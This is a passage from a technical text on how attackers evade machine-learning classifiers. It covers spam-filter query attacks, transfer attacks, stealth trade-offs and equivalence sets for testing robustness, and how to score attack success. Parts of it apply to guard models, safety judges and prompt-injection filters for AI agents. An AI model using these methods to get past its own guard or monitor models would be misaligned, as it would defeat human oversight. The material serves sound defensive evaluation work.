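In every row, the median attack cost was at most 17% above the minimum possible, and no attack exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. A list of 1,000 random words worked nearly as well as a whole dictionary and needed less than a tenth of the queries. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy that could not start because swapping words in the body of the two starting messages never isolated a word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

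Many of the thousands of queries used on one message go toward keeping the changes to it small. An attacker who will accept any version that passes may need far fewer. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports an attack that cut a logistic regression classifier's accuracy from 89% to 2.4% with about 78 queries per message, changing 22% of the words. A nearest-neighbour classifier in the same test was still 30% accurate after the attack, but it had been only 48% accurate before.

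### Four levels of knowledge

Lowd and Meek's spammer sees the classifier's verdicts, while the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game has complete information. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call full knowledge of the model and its training data the *white-box* setting. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. It helps to divide the black-box setting by what the answers contain, and to add the case where the attacker practises on a different model.

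| Level | What the attacker has | How the attacker finds an evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The model's parameters | Calculates the effect of each change directly |
| Scores only | A score for each submitted input | Makes one change at a time and keeps those that lower the score |
| Verdicts only | "Flagged" or "passed" for each submitted input | Looks for inputs close to the point where the verdict changes |
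| Transfer | A substitute model | Evades the substitute, then sends the result to the real classifier |

An attacker with full access can compute the *gradient*, a list of the rates at which the score changes as each feature changes. In a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights. Attackers have this access whenever a developer publishes a guard model's weights.

An attacker who can see a simple classifier's scores needs few queries to learn which edits help. If 20 edits are possible and their effects on the score add up, 21 queries are enough to measure every effect, one for the original message and one for each edit. An attacker who sees only verdicts faces about a million combinations of the same edits. Methods like Lowd and Meek's avoid trying them all, but hiding the scores still makes the attacker do more work.

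In a transfer attack, the attacker can search for an evasion against a substitute model without querying the real classifier. The attacker can train the substitute on public data or on verdicts collected earlier. In the repeated version of Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the latest filter's outputs and plans the next edits against that copy, which performed about as well as the filter. An evasion that beats the substitute may still fail against the real classifier, so the attacker has to try it there at least once to find out.

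Defenders have to decide how much to rely on secrecy. Gilmer and colleagues repeat Huang and colleagues' advice that a secure system should rely on as few secrets as possible, along with their warning that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make an analysis too pessimistic. Secrets also become less useful to the defender over time. Lowd and Meek left open whether an attacker's knowledge stays useful when the defender retrains often.

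### Trading stealth against profit

So far the attacker has paid for each edit. A disguise can also reduce what the attack earns. Someone committing click fraud, which makes money from fake clicks on advertisements, can target cheap keywords to attract less attention, but each click then pays less. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio study this trade-off in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. An attack v earns a reward R(v), and detection costs the attacker a fixed amount c_d, so the payoff is

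R(v) − c_d if the classifier detects the attack, and R(v) if it does not.

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus c_fa for each false alarm. Dritsoula and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues had mostly studied a single move by each side.

A fixed threshold usually can't be an equilibrium, because the attacker would choose the most profitable attack just below it. The defender instead picks a threshold on the attacker's reward at random, so that bigger attacks are more likely to be caught. The attacker will use attacks of different sizes only if the extra risk exactly cancels the extra reward, so each additional unit of reward must raise the chance of detection by 1/c_d. In one of the paper's examples c_d is 120, so an attack that earns 12 more is 10 percentage points more likely to be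 caught.

The attacker's best response is to imitate normal users, but only in the range where attacks pay best. If a share p of users are attackers and P_N(v) is the probability that a normal user produces the behaviour v, the attacker uses v with probability

((1 − p) / p) × (c_fa / c_d) × P_N(v)

wherever detection is possible but uncertain, apart from possible exceptions at the ends of the range. It follows that the odds of an attack, given v, are c_fa to c_d throughout this range. With the example's false alarm cost of 140, those odds are 7 to 6, a probability of about 54%. At exactly these odds, flagging and passing are equally good for the defender, so the features no longer help.

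When false alarms do more harm to the defender, the defender tends to set higher thresholds, and the attacker gains more. If the attacker's rewards become very large compared with the penalty for being detected, the attacker stops hiding and attacks at full strength, even though the classifier catches every attack.

The paper also simulates a defender who starts to measure a second feature. The defender did better while the attacker was unaware of the new feature, but lost much of the benefit once the attacker knew about it and adapted.

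These results depend on the assumption that the attacker keeps the reward after being caught. That assumption is reasonable for a malicious app that earns money until a store removes it, or for a publisher of fake news. Dritsoula and colleagues say it does not suit a spam filter, because a blocked email earns nothing.

### Many attempts

A classifier that stops 99% of attempts gives the attacker a 1% chance each time. If every attempt has the same chance q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

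1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a defense cuts the chance of success per attempt by a factor of ten, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants an agent to forward a confidential invoice needs to succeed only once, but a spammer needs volume and may not cover the costs if one message in 100 is delivered.

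Attempts are often not independent. Most classifiers classify the same input the same way every time, so sending one blocked message 100 times amounts to a single attempt. Variants of a message also tend to share the features that got the original blocked. Suppose that 90% of attackers have content that the classifier blocks in every form, while the other 10% have an independent 10% chance of success with each variant. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but only about 10% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts, compared with 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance.

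Learning from failures has the opposite effect. If the chance of success on each attempt starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every failure, the attacker has a 99.8% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Once one version has passed, the attacker can keep sending it until the defender changes something.

A rate limit spreads the attempts over time. At five a day per account, 100 attempts take 20 days, but someone with 20 accounts can make them all in one day. The limit delays an attacker more when the attack needs many queries. Lowd and Meek's attack with the lowest median number of queries, 9,000, would take 90 days at 100 test messages a day.

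Banning accounts makes failed attempts cost money. If a service closes an account after its first blocked attempt, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt loses 99 accounts, on average, before an attempt succeeds. The attack is worthwhile only if success is worth more than those accounts, which cost about $10 in total at 10 cents each and about $2,000 at $20 each. Gilmer and colleagues say it may be realistic to assume that attackers get few queries in some settings, such as a social media site that bans people the first time they try to upload pornography.

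The same arithmetic applies to honest users. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A service that banned people on the first flag would lose most of its active users, so it needs a very low false positive rate or a human review before each ban.

Rate limits and bans don't help if attackers can run the classifier themselves. Someone with a copy of an antivirus program or a published guard model can make all the failed attempts in private and send only the one that works.

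### Attackers who want false alarms

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game cannot alter legitimate mail and gains nothing when the filter blocks it. Other attackers want harmless inputs blocked. A company could post a comment on a competitor's web page that looks like a prompt injection, so that shopping agents refuse to read the page. One alarm may be enough to stop an agent's task, so this kind of sabotage may take little effort.

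An attacker can also flood reviewers with false alarms. In the earlier example, 990 of the classifier's 1,980 alarms are genuine. If someone sends 10,000 harmless decoys that the classifier flags, the total rises to 11,980 alarms and precision falls from 50% to about 8%. Reviewers may start to ignore alarms, or the defender may raise the threshold, which makes real attacks easier to disguise. Attackers normally affect the false positive rate less than any other measure, but that changes when they write some of the benign inputs.

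### Do academic attacks resemble real ones?

Much of the research on evasion uses attacks that criminals may never have tried. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed papers that propose defences against altered inputs, most of them for image classifiers, and found that well over fifty used roughly the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small numerical distance of the original. Many of the papers justify the rules on security grounds, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers need their changes to be undetectable.

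They then went through the usual examples. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers, but knocking the sign over requires no machine learning and works against every model. A malware author can use any program that delivers the payload, and so has no reason to start from a random file in the defender's training set or to keep the changes small. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result.

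Gilmer and colleagues also describe the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier with errors on its test set is vulnerable to this, and several of the defences they reviewed had made those errors more common.

They supported this with an experiment on a handwritten-digit classifier that nobody had yet broken under the usual rules. When they altered the background pixels freely but left the digit readable, the classifier failed on every image. Drawing randomly placed lines across the image also caused errors, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model. Handwritten digits are not a security problem, but the result shows that resistance to small changes may be weak evidence of resistance to large, obvious ones.

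*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, came out of a collaboration between industry and academia that could not identify anyone using gradients to craft real attacks, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds reasons specific to systems that watch network traffic: outsiders can't see the model's parameters, the system isn't built to answer their queries, and traffic features depend on one another, which restricts what an attacker can change. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks, and most defences against gradient-based attacks as a poor use of resources.

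The lack of known cases is evidence about what attackers usually do, but it has limits. Defenders can't tell from a file that gets past a detector how its author found it, and they know most about the attacks they caught. Published guard models also weaken the argument about access, since anyone can compute their gradients.

The more important reply is that evasion doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which attacks a model that routes files in Gmail, notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing a gradient. Lowd and Meek's spammer came within 17% of the minimum cost in the median case by looking only at which messages arrived. The critics' own six-query attack on digits is an even simpler example.

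The critics' argument is therefore a good reason to doubt defences tested only against small, gradient-based changes, but it does little to justify trusting a classifier that no one has attacked with gradients. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues warn against neglecting simple, likely attacks. They praise work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling telltale words and built a filter to withstand the misspellings.

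Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his co-authors' suggestion that a classifier with more errors should be easier to attack. He argues that the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against several models. A gradient-based method can lead straight to an error that random testing would almost never find. He thinks researchers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness by estimating how a system will be used, since most systems face attackers on some inputs but not all.

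## When two inputs count as the same thing presented differently

Resistance to small numerical changes is weak evidence of security, but a test that allowed every change would be no better. A scam message with all its words replaced may no longer be a scam, and a filter that passes it has made no mistake. Testers need a rule for which changes count. The *equivalence set* of an item x contains every presentation that keeps the property the classifier should detect and that the attacker is able to produce:

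E(x) = {x′ : x′ keeps the relevant property of x, and the attacker can produce x′}.

The correct verdict on x is then also the correct verdict on every member of E(x).

Whether two inputs count as equivalent depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Two texts might demand a fee for a parcel and differ only in the courier they name. They are equivalent for a filter that detects parcel scams, but not for one that detects impersonation of a particular courier.

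"Equivalence" is used more loosely here than in mathematics, where it must hold in both directions and across any number of steps. An attacker who can add text to a document but can't delete any may be able to turn x into x′ but not x′ back into x. Small changes in meaning can also add up, so that the fiftieth rewording means something quite different from the original even though each was faithful to the one before. Testers should therefore compare each presentation with the original item.

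Attackers who can choose what content to send have more presentations to try. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish *content-preserving* changes, where the attacker must keep the content of a given item, from *content-constrained* inputs, which can be anything that carries the right kind of content. Someone who wants to post a compromising photo of a particular person must keep that person recognisable, whereas a spammer willing to advertise any of a thousand products can search the presentations of all thousand advertisements for one that gets past the classifier.

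### Who judges sameness

The right judge of whether two inputs count as the same is the person or machine that the content has to work on. For a scam message, that is the reader. A version with misspellings or a strange layout still counts as the same message as long as the reader understands what to do.

A reader learns the same thing from "The library closes at 5 pm this Friday" and "This Friday, the library shuts at 17:00." The wording and order can change, but the place, the day, the time and the fact of closing must stay the same. "The library closes at 5 pm on Fridays" doesn't count as the same message, although it differs from the first sentence by only a few characters, because it is about every Friday.

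Whether two programs count as the same depends on what they do when run. If a script prints the average of a list of temperatures, renaming its variables or adding comments changes the file but not the result. Full equivalence requires that both versions print the same output and write the same files for every possible input. Two versions may agree on every ordinary list but differ on an empty one, where one prints 0 and the other crashes. A security classifier usually needs less than full equivalence. If it detects programs that delete backups, two versions count as the same when both delete the backups, even if their error messages differ.

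Whether two commands are equivalent depends on the software that interprets them, so the same pair can be equivalent on one machine and not on another. For example, commands to open Notes.txt and notes.txt refer to the same file under the usual Windows settings but to two different files on most Linux systems.

When someone gives an instruction to an AI assistant, the receiving model takes the place of the parser. "Put lunch with Priya in my calendar for noon on Tuesday" and its French translation are equivalent if the assistant responds to both with the same action, for the same person, day and time. Equivalence depends on the model's response rather than on human judgment. If the model can't decode an encoded version of the request, that version isn't equivalent, even if an expert could decode it by hand. Conversely, Gilmer and colleagues cite work on hidden voice commands, which voice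 assistants obey even though people can't understand them. Because language models can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, a tester has to compare how often each version produces the action.

### Changing the numbers and changing the object

Many tests change the features that a classifier computes from a message or file, without producing a real message or file that has the changed features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a notation for the difference between changing the features and changing the object. Real objects, such as programs or PDFs, make up the *problem space*, and lists of features make up the *feature space*. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a list x = φ(z). A feature-space attack adds a list of numbers δ to x and checks whether the classifier passes x +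 δ. A problem-space attack applies a transformation T to the object, so the classifier receives φ(T(z)).

Feature-space tests are quick, but their results may not correspond to anything an attacker could send. For software, the feature map φ has no inverse, because a given list of features may match many programs or none. Pierazzi and colleagues call the difficulty of getting from features back to an object the *inverse feature-mapping problem*.

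In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, for example, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained classifiers on 10,000 web addresses, each described by 48 features with two or three possible values, and let an attacker shift every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was 98% accurate on the unaltered data, but its accuracy averaged about 36% over the range of shifts under one of the attacks.

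No phisher could make these changes. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest permitted shift is 0.15, but an address either contains a given symbol or doesn't. A real change to the address would move the feature from 0 to 1, which is at least two standard deviations and exceeds the test's limit. The three-valued features have the same problem if their values are evenly spaced. The experiment shows that the classifier is sensitive to tiny input shifts, but it doesn't show whether a phisher could get an address past the classifier.

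Changes to real objects also have side effects. To add one innocent-looking function call to a program, an attacker has to supply its parameters and import the code it depends on, and these additions can alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call them *side-effect features* and write them as η, so that

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Suppose the call lowers the program's score by 2, but the supporting code adds features that raise it by 0.5 and 0.8. The attacker gains only 0.7. The same insertion might gain the full 2 in a program that already has those features.

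Feature-space tests can still rule out real evasions. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real evasion can exist only if a feature-space evasion exists within the limits that real objects obey. If a tester shows that no list of features within those limits evades the classifier, then no real object can evade it either. When the attacker can set every feature freely, as with the pixels of an image file, a feature-space evasion also guarantees a real one. However, the limits must cover everything a real change can do, and a bound of 0.3 standard deviations on yes/no features is too narrow for that.

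### Four constraints on a real change

Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone designing a problem-space attack should state four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make automatically. Some attackers can add code to a program but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the original and the altered object agree on a chosen set of tests. For a program, a typical test checks that a given input still produces the same output.
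- **Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the altered object would take it for a genuine one.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives any processing that happens before classification and doesn't involve machine learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

They then used these constraints to compare attacks from several fields, including their own on Android apps.

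| Input | Available transformations | Evidence that semantics survive | Plausibility | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Change characters or words | Uses look-alike characters and words with similar meanings | Few edits, plus a user study | Not explicitly considered |
| PDF | Add or remove parts of the file's structure | Network activity still occurs in a sandbox | A PDF reader still opens the file | May not survive the removal of incidental features, such as font objects |
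| Source code, to disguise its author | Apply a fixed list of code changes | Each change is safe by design | A survey of developers | Survives reformatting |
| Android app | Add code from other apps | The added code never runs | The code comes from real apps, and the altered app starts on an emulator | Survives the removal of redundant code |

Only the first two constraints define the equivalence set as the term is used here. Plausibility matters when somebody looks at the input. If no analyst will open a malicious file before it runs, it can look as odd as the attacker likes, and a tester who discards odd-looking files will miss real evasions.

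Preprocessing is part of the defender's system. If a mail server strips hidden text before classification, messages that differ only in hidden text reach the classifier in the same form. Testers can account for this by sending inputs through the whole system. Pierazzi and colleagues formally require preprocessing to leave the altered object unchanged, but an attack can still succeed if preprocessing changes the object and the resulting version gets past the classifier. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the same paper, replace this constraint with "absent artifacts".

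### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

Each presentation added to a set gives the classifier another chance to fail, so measured robustness can only stay the same or fall as the set grows. A set that is too narrow therefore overstates robustness, while one that is too wide counts correct verdicts as failures.

Testers often use narrow sets because they are convenient. A tester with a program that swaps synonyms might try a thousand versions of each scam message and find that the filter flags them all. If attackers then send the original text as a screenshot, the test doesn't show whether the filter will catch it, and trying another thousand synonyms wouldn't have helped. A limit on the number of changed words or characters also makes the set too narrow when readers would accept a much larger change.

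Sets that are too wide include changes that alter the correct verdict.

| Original | Altered version | What changed | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the £2 fee today." | "Ignore texts that say 'Your parcel is on hold. Pay the £2 fee today.'" | A quotation inside a warning | Harmful becomes harmless |
| "You must pay a fee to get your parcel." | "You must not pay a fee to get your parcel." | A negation | Harmful becomes harmless |
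| "Send the invoice to our accountant." | "Send the invoice to this new address." | The recipient | Harmless may become harmful |

All three altered versions share most of their words with the original, so a tester who relied on word overlap would probably accept them. Overlap measures how much the wording changed, not whether the altered version still has the property.

Researchers have published attacks that change an input's meaning as well as its presentation. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) discusses earlier work on *universal triggers*, short pieces of text that change a model's prediction when added to many different inputs. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the triggers also changed the meaning of the sentences, so the model's new predictions were correct. The thesis therefore searches for triggers that also keep a high score for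 similarity of meaning.

The damage is greater if a developer trains on the set. A classifier that learns to give the same verdict with and without "not" will block fraud warnings along with fraud.

Some cases remain arguable, such as a scam so garbled that half its readers would give up. Testers should decide how to treat these cases before they run the test. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss an embarrassing evasion by deciding afterwards that it was never equivalent to the original.

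### Why no method can compare every pair of programs

For programs, "behaves the same" has an exact meaning, but no algorithm can check it in every case. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends on what the program computes rather than how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't. Computing the same results as a particular program is one such property.

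A short argument shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether two programs behave the same. Take any program M and any input w, and write two new programs:

1. Program A runs M on w, discards M's output, and then prints "done".
2. Program B prints "done" straight away.

If M stops on w, A and B both print "done", so they produce the same result. If M runs forever, A never prints anything. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether M stops on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every M and w, so the checker can't exist.

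The theorem rules out a method that is always right, but some methods can still work on many pairs. For example, a tool can prove that renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is answerable in principle, but they have far too many possible states to check.

Running two deterministic programs on the same input can show that they aren't equivalent, but programs that agree on a million inputs may still differ on the next. Pierazzi and colleagues note that semantic equivalence is generally undecidable, so they define it relative to a set of tests. Two objects count as equivalent if they agree on every test in the set, which means that weak tests can leave real differences undetected.

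### Checks that testers use instead

One approach is to use only changes that are *safe by construction*, meaning that their design guarantees the property survives. Pierazzi and colleagues did this when they attacked Android malware detectors by adding code that never runs. They also installed and started each altered app on an emulator, but called this a smoke test because it couldn't explore every path through the app. Every app they successfully altered evaded the detector, but this result excludes apps on which the software tool raised an error.

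A guarantee by design can fail if the tool has a bug or the argument depends on a false assumption. For example, adding unused code to a program can break it if the program checks its own file size and refuses to start when the size is wrong. Testing only changes with such guarantees also tends to make the set of changes too narrow, because attackers can use a change that works nine times out of ten.

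Execution tests can find these failures, but only in the parts of the program that run. A program that acts only on a certain date may appear unchanged or harmless on every other day. Many programs also behave differently from run to run, so an exact comparison would reject some unaltered programs.

For text, testers can ask people to answer questions about the altered version. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), which tests reading-comprehension models, two annotators read altered passages and answered a question about each. They marked the shortest stretch of text that answered the question, or left the answer blank if they thought there wasn't one. If only one of them was right, a third annotator broke the tie. This measures whether people can still use the text, which is better evidence than a general impression that two passages are similar.

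The study measured agreement between the annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share expected if they had answered independently. The correction can be large. Suppose two raters each accept 90% of the altered texts and agree on 90% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Raters can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if neither of them notices a changed account number.

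Language models are much cheaper judges, and tests that paraphrase prompts for guard models often need thousands of judgements. *perturber* (2026), a service that alters text while trying to keep its meaning, used a model judge to compare originals with altered versions. The judge found the same meaning in every pair that differed in formatting, normalisation or padding, and in 74% of the pairs with word-level changes. It gave low scores to character-level changes even though, according to the paper, a reader can still recover the meaning. It also judged that restructuring JSON, a common data format, changed the message. That result comes from only one or two inputs, but it shows the risk of using a judge of prose to assess text that a parser will read. A tester who trusted these verdicts would discard valid presentations and make the set too narrow.

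A judge can also score well by approving texts that barely changed. *perturber* therefore reports, alongside the judge's verdict, the *edit distance*, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Similarity scores from a language model's internal representation were less useful because they rose and fell with the verdict.

Model judges make mistakes even on unaltered text. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack on text classifiers, used GPT-4o to assess altered film reviews and news items. GPT-4o gave the correct label to 91.5% of the original reviews and 89.4% of the original news items. When it mislabels an altered text, the alteration may have changed the meaning, or GPT-4o may have mislabelled the original too. If a judge resembles the classifier under test, a presentation that misleads one may also mislead the other.

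Even a few mistakes in judging which versions are valid can distort the results, because invalid versions can be much more common among apparent evasions than among all accepted versions. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 versions of various scam messages, and 100 of them are no longer scams. A judge accepts all 900 valid versions and mistakenly accepts 20 of the others, so only about 2% of the accepted versions are invalid. If the classifier passes 5% of the valid versions and 90% of the invalid ones, the tester will count 45 real evasions and 18 false ones, so 29% of the apparent evasions will be invalid. A random sample of all the accepted versions would contain only about 2% invalid versions on average, so testers should check the ones the classifier passed.

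### Reporting validity beside attack success

*PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on Windows malware detectors, reports a measure of this kind. Its *attack success rate* is the share of initially flagged files for which the attack produced a version that the detector passed. Its *semantics preservation rate* is the share of those successful versions that still behave like the original:

SPR = successful versions that keep their behaviour / all successful versions.

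To estimate it, the study ran each original file twice and its altered version once in a sandbox, and recorded the sequence of requests the program made to Windows in each run. It measured the difference between two sequences as their edit distance divided by the length of the longer one. Because malware can behave differently from run to run, the study first compared the two runs of each original and set a limit at the 99.5th percentile of those differences. An altered file passed if its difference from the first run of the original was below this limit.

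The study tested three detectors, each at two thresholds.

| Detector | Detector's false positive rate | Best attack success rate | Successful versions checked | Semantics preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | 100% | 211 | 86.3% |
| MalConv | 1% | 99.5% | 300 | 87.0% |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 96.8% | 300 | 90.0% |
| MalGraph | 1% | 96.9% | 300 | 93.0% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 97.4% | 300 | 93.7% |
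| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 85.0% | 295 | 97.0% |

Of the 1,706 altered files, 147 (8.6%) failed the check. Of these, 64 behaved too differently from the original, and 83 made fewer than 20 requests to Windows, which may mean that they crashed or stopped early. The attack was designed to preserve behaviour in every case. For two of the detectors, files failed mainly because the alteration moved data that some programs expect at a fixed position in their own file. Ordinary variation between runs explains little of the total, because the limit would fail only about 0.5% of unaltered files.

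The check may also have passed some files it should have failed. Each row of the table has a single limit, based on the variation among all the originals in that group. If some of them were erratic, the limit would be loose enough for a normally stable program to change a lot and still pass. A similar sequence of requests is only indirect evidence that the harmful effect survived.

The study checked a file only if both runs of the original made at least 20 requests, because a few differences in a short sequence can look like a large change. The rule is sensible but excludes many files. In the first row, the attack succeeded on all 559 files, but only 211 were eligible for the check, and about 182 of those passed. The other 348 were not checked, so the share of all 559 that kept their behaviour could be anywhere from 33% to 95%.

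## Scoring a classifier over sets of equivalent inputs

On a fixed test set, a classifier gives one verdict per item. When a tester has several equivalent versions of an item, the classifier gives a verdict on each, and the tester has to combine them into a score. Suppose a filter judges five scam messages, each in four versions.

| Message | Original | Reworded | Translated | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
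| A | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| B | flagged | flagged | passed | flagged |
| C | flagged | passed | passed | flagged |
| D | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| E | passed | flagged | passed | passed |

The classifier's output h(x) is 1 if it flags x and 0 if it passes x. There are N harmful items with k presentations each, and x_ij is presentation j of item i, with j = 1 for the original.

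| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recall | (1/N) Σ_i h(x_i1) | 3/5 = 60% |
| Average recall over presentations | (1/Nk) Σ_i Σ_j h(x_ij) | 10/20 = 50% |
| Worst-case recall | (1/N) Σ_i min_j h(x_ij) | 1/5 = 20% |
| Flip rate | share of items with h(x_ij) ≠ h(x_i1) for at least one j | 3/5 = 60% |
| Attack success rate | Σ_i h(x_i1)(1 − min_j h(x_ij)) / Σ_i h(x_i1) | 2/3 = 67% |

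Message A is the only one the filter flags in every presentation. Its verdict changes for B, C and E. An attacker who starts with the three messages the filter originally flagged can get two of them through.

When the attack success rate counts only items that the classifier caught before the attack, it gives recall under attack directly:

recall under attack = ordinary recall × (1 − attack success rate).

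In the table, 60% × (1 − 2/3) = 20%. A classifier with 95% ordinary recall and a 60% attack success rate has 38% recall under attack (95% × 40%).

The flip rate also counts changes in the other direction, from missed to flagged. If R is ordinary recall, S is the attack success rate, and G is the share of originally missed items that the classifier flags in some other presentation, the flip rate on harmful items is R × S + (1 − R) × G. Message E contributes to the second term, but its flip does not harm the defender, since the attacker can already evade the classifier by sending the original.

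Worst-case recall is defined over every presentation in the equivalence set. A tester has only k of them, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true value.

### Which items the attack success rate counts

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different ratios. If a classifier flags 950 of 1,000 harmful items and an attack gets 570 of those 950 through, the attack succeeds on 570/950 = 60% of the flagged items. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the number of adversarial examples by the number of sampled items, which would give 570/1,000 = 57%. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it, which would give 95% − 38% = 57 percentage points. A tester who also counted as successes the 50 items the classifier missed before the attack would report 62%.

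The differences are larger for a weak classifier. If it catches 20% of harmful items and the attack defeats half of those, the attack's success rate is 50% of the caught items but 10% of all harmful items. The second figure makes the classifier look robust because the classifier already misses 80% of harmful items without an attack.

Small samples can also mislead. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) reports a 100% success rate for an attack that changed a language model's verdict on all nine sentences counted. The model had misclassified a tenth sentence before the attack.

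The success rate also depends on which attack is used. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, ran several published attacks against one classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. Its ordinary accuracy was 77.3%. This fell to 64.6% under HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose word swaps, and to 2.2% under TextFooler, which tries words of similar meaning. HotFlip therefore succeeded on about 16% of the sentences the classifier first got right, and TextFooler on about 97%.

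### Why average recall does not determine worst-case recall

Suppose each item has 20 presentations, and a classifier flags 95% of them overall. Its worst-case recall depends on how the misses are spread over the items.

| Where the misses fall | Average recall | Worst-case recall |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier always misses 5% of items and always catches the rest | 95% | 95% |
| It catches each presentation independently with a 95% chance | 95% | 0.95^20 ≈ 36% |
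| It misses each item in exactly one of its 20 presentations | 95% | 0% |

If each item has k presentations and average recall is A, worst-case recall can be anything from max(0, 1 − k(1 − A)) to A. The lower bound holds because an item counts as missed in the worst case only if at least one of its presentations is missed, so there can't be more such items than missed presentations.

Reporting recall separately for each kind of presentation also doesn't give worst-case recall. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) gives false negative and false positive rates by writing style for four models that judge whether replies are safe. These rates show which style the models handle worst overall, but an attacker can choose a different style for each item. If a classifier has 95% recall in each of ten styles and misses a different 5% of the items in each, its worst-case recall is 50%.

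Worst-case scores also fall as the tester adds presentations, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many were used. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) measured this for Llama-2-70B-chat, a language model that answers questions. Its average score was 29.2 with one wording per question. When only the worst wording of each question counted, the score was 21.0 with two wordings, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with eleven. The eleventh wording lowered the score by only about half a point, so ten paraphrases may be enough to measure this sensitivity.

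Random variation can also cause flips, because some classifiers built on language models give different verdicts on the same text. If 1% of repeat verdicts differ from the first, 20 independent repeats of an unaltered message will produce at least one flip 18% of the time. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often each of eight safety judges changed its verdict on identical text, and used that rate as a noise floor. It tested the judges on 600 chatbot replies, half harmful and half refusals, placed in nine "wrappers" meant to preserve the content. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but wrappers that altered only the tone flipped up to 2.1% of verdicts on the vulnerable judges, several times their noise floors.

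### Scoring benign inputs by natural variation

A worst-case score suits harmful inputs because an attacker can look for a version that passes. Someone sending a delivery notice doesn't look for the wording most likely to trigger a false alarm. Suppose each benign message has 20 possible wordings, and a classifier has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one. About 18% of the messages would have at least one wording that the classifier flags, but a sender who picks one wording has a 1% chance of being flagged.

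The right score for benign inputs is the ordinary false positive rate on a sample of real traffic, where each equivalent form of an input counts in proportion to how often people use it.

An average false positive rate can hide false alarms that repeatedly affect the same people. If a firm's invoice template always triggers the filter, its invoices have a false positive rate of 100%, however low the overall rate is. Breaking the rate down by sender or message type can reveal such cases. The worst case also matters for benign inputs when a saboteur writes them to trigger false alarms.

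### Three definitions of adversarial risk

The theoretical literature usually describes the allowed changes by a distance rather than an equivalence set. It then asks how likely it is that a randomly drawn input x has a failure nearby:

Risk_r = P(some x′ within distance r of x counts as a failure).

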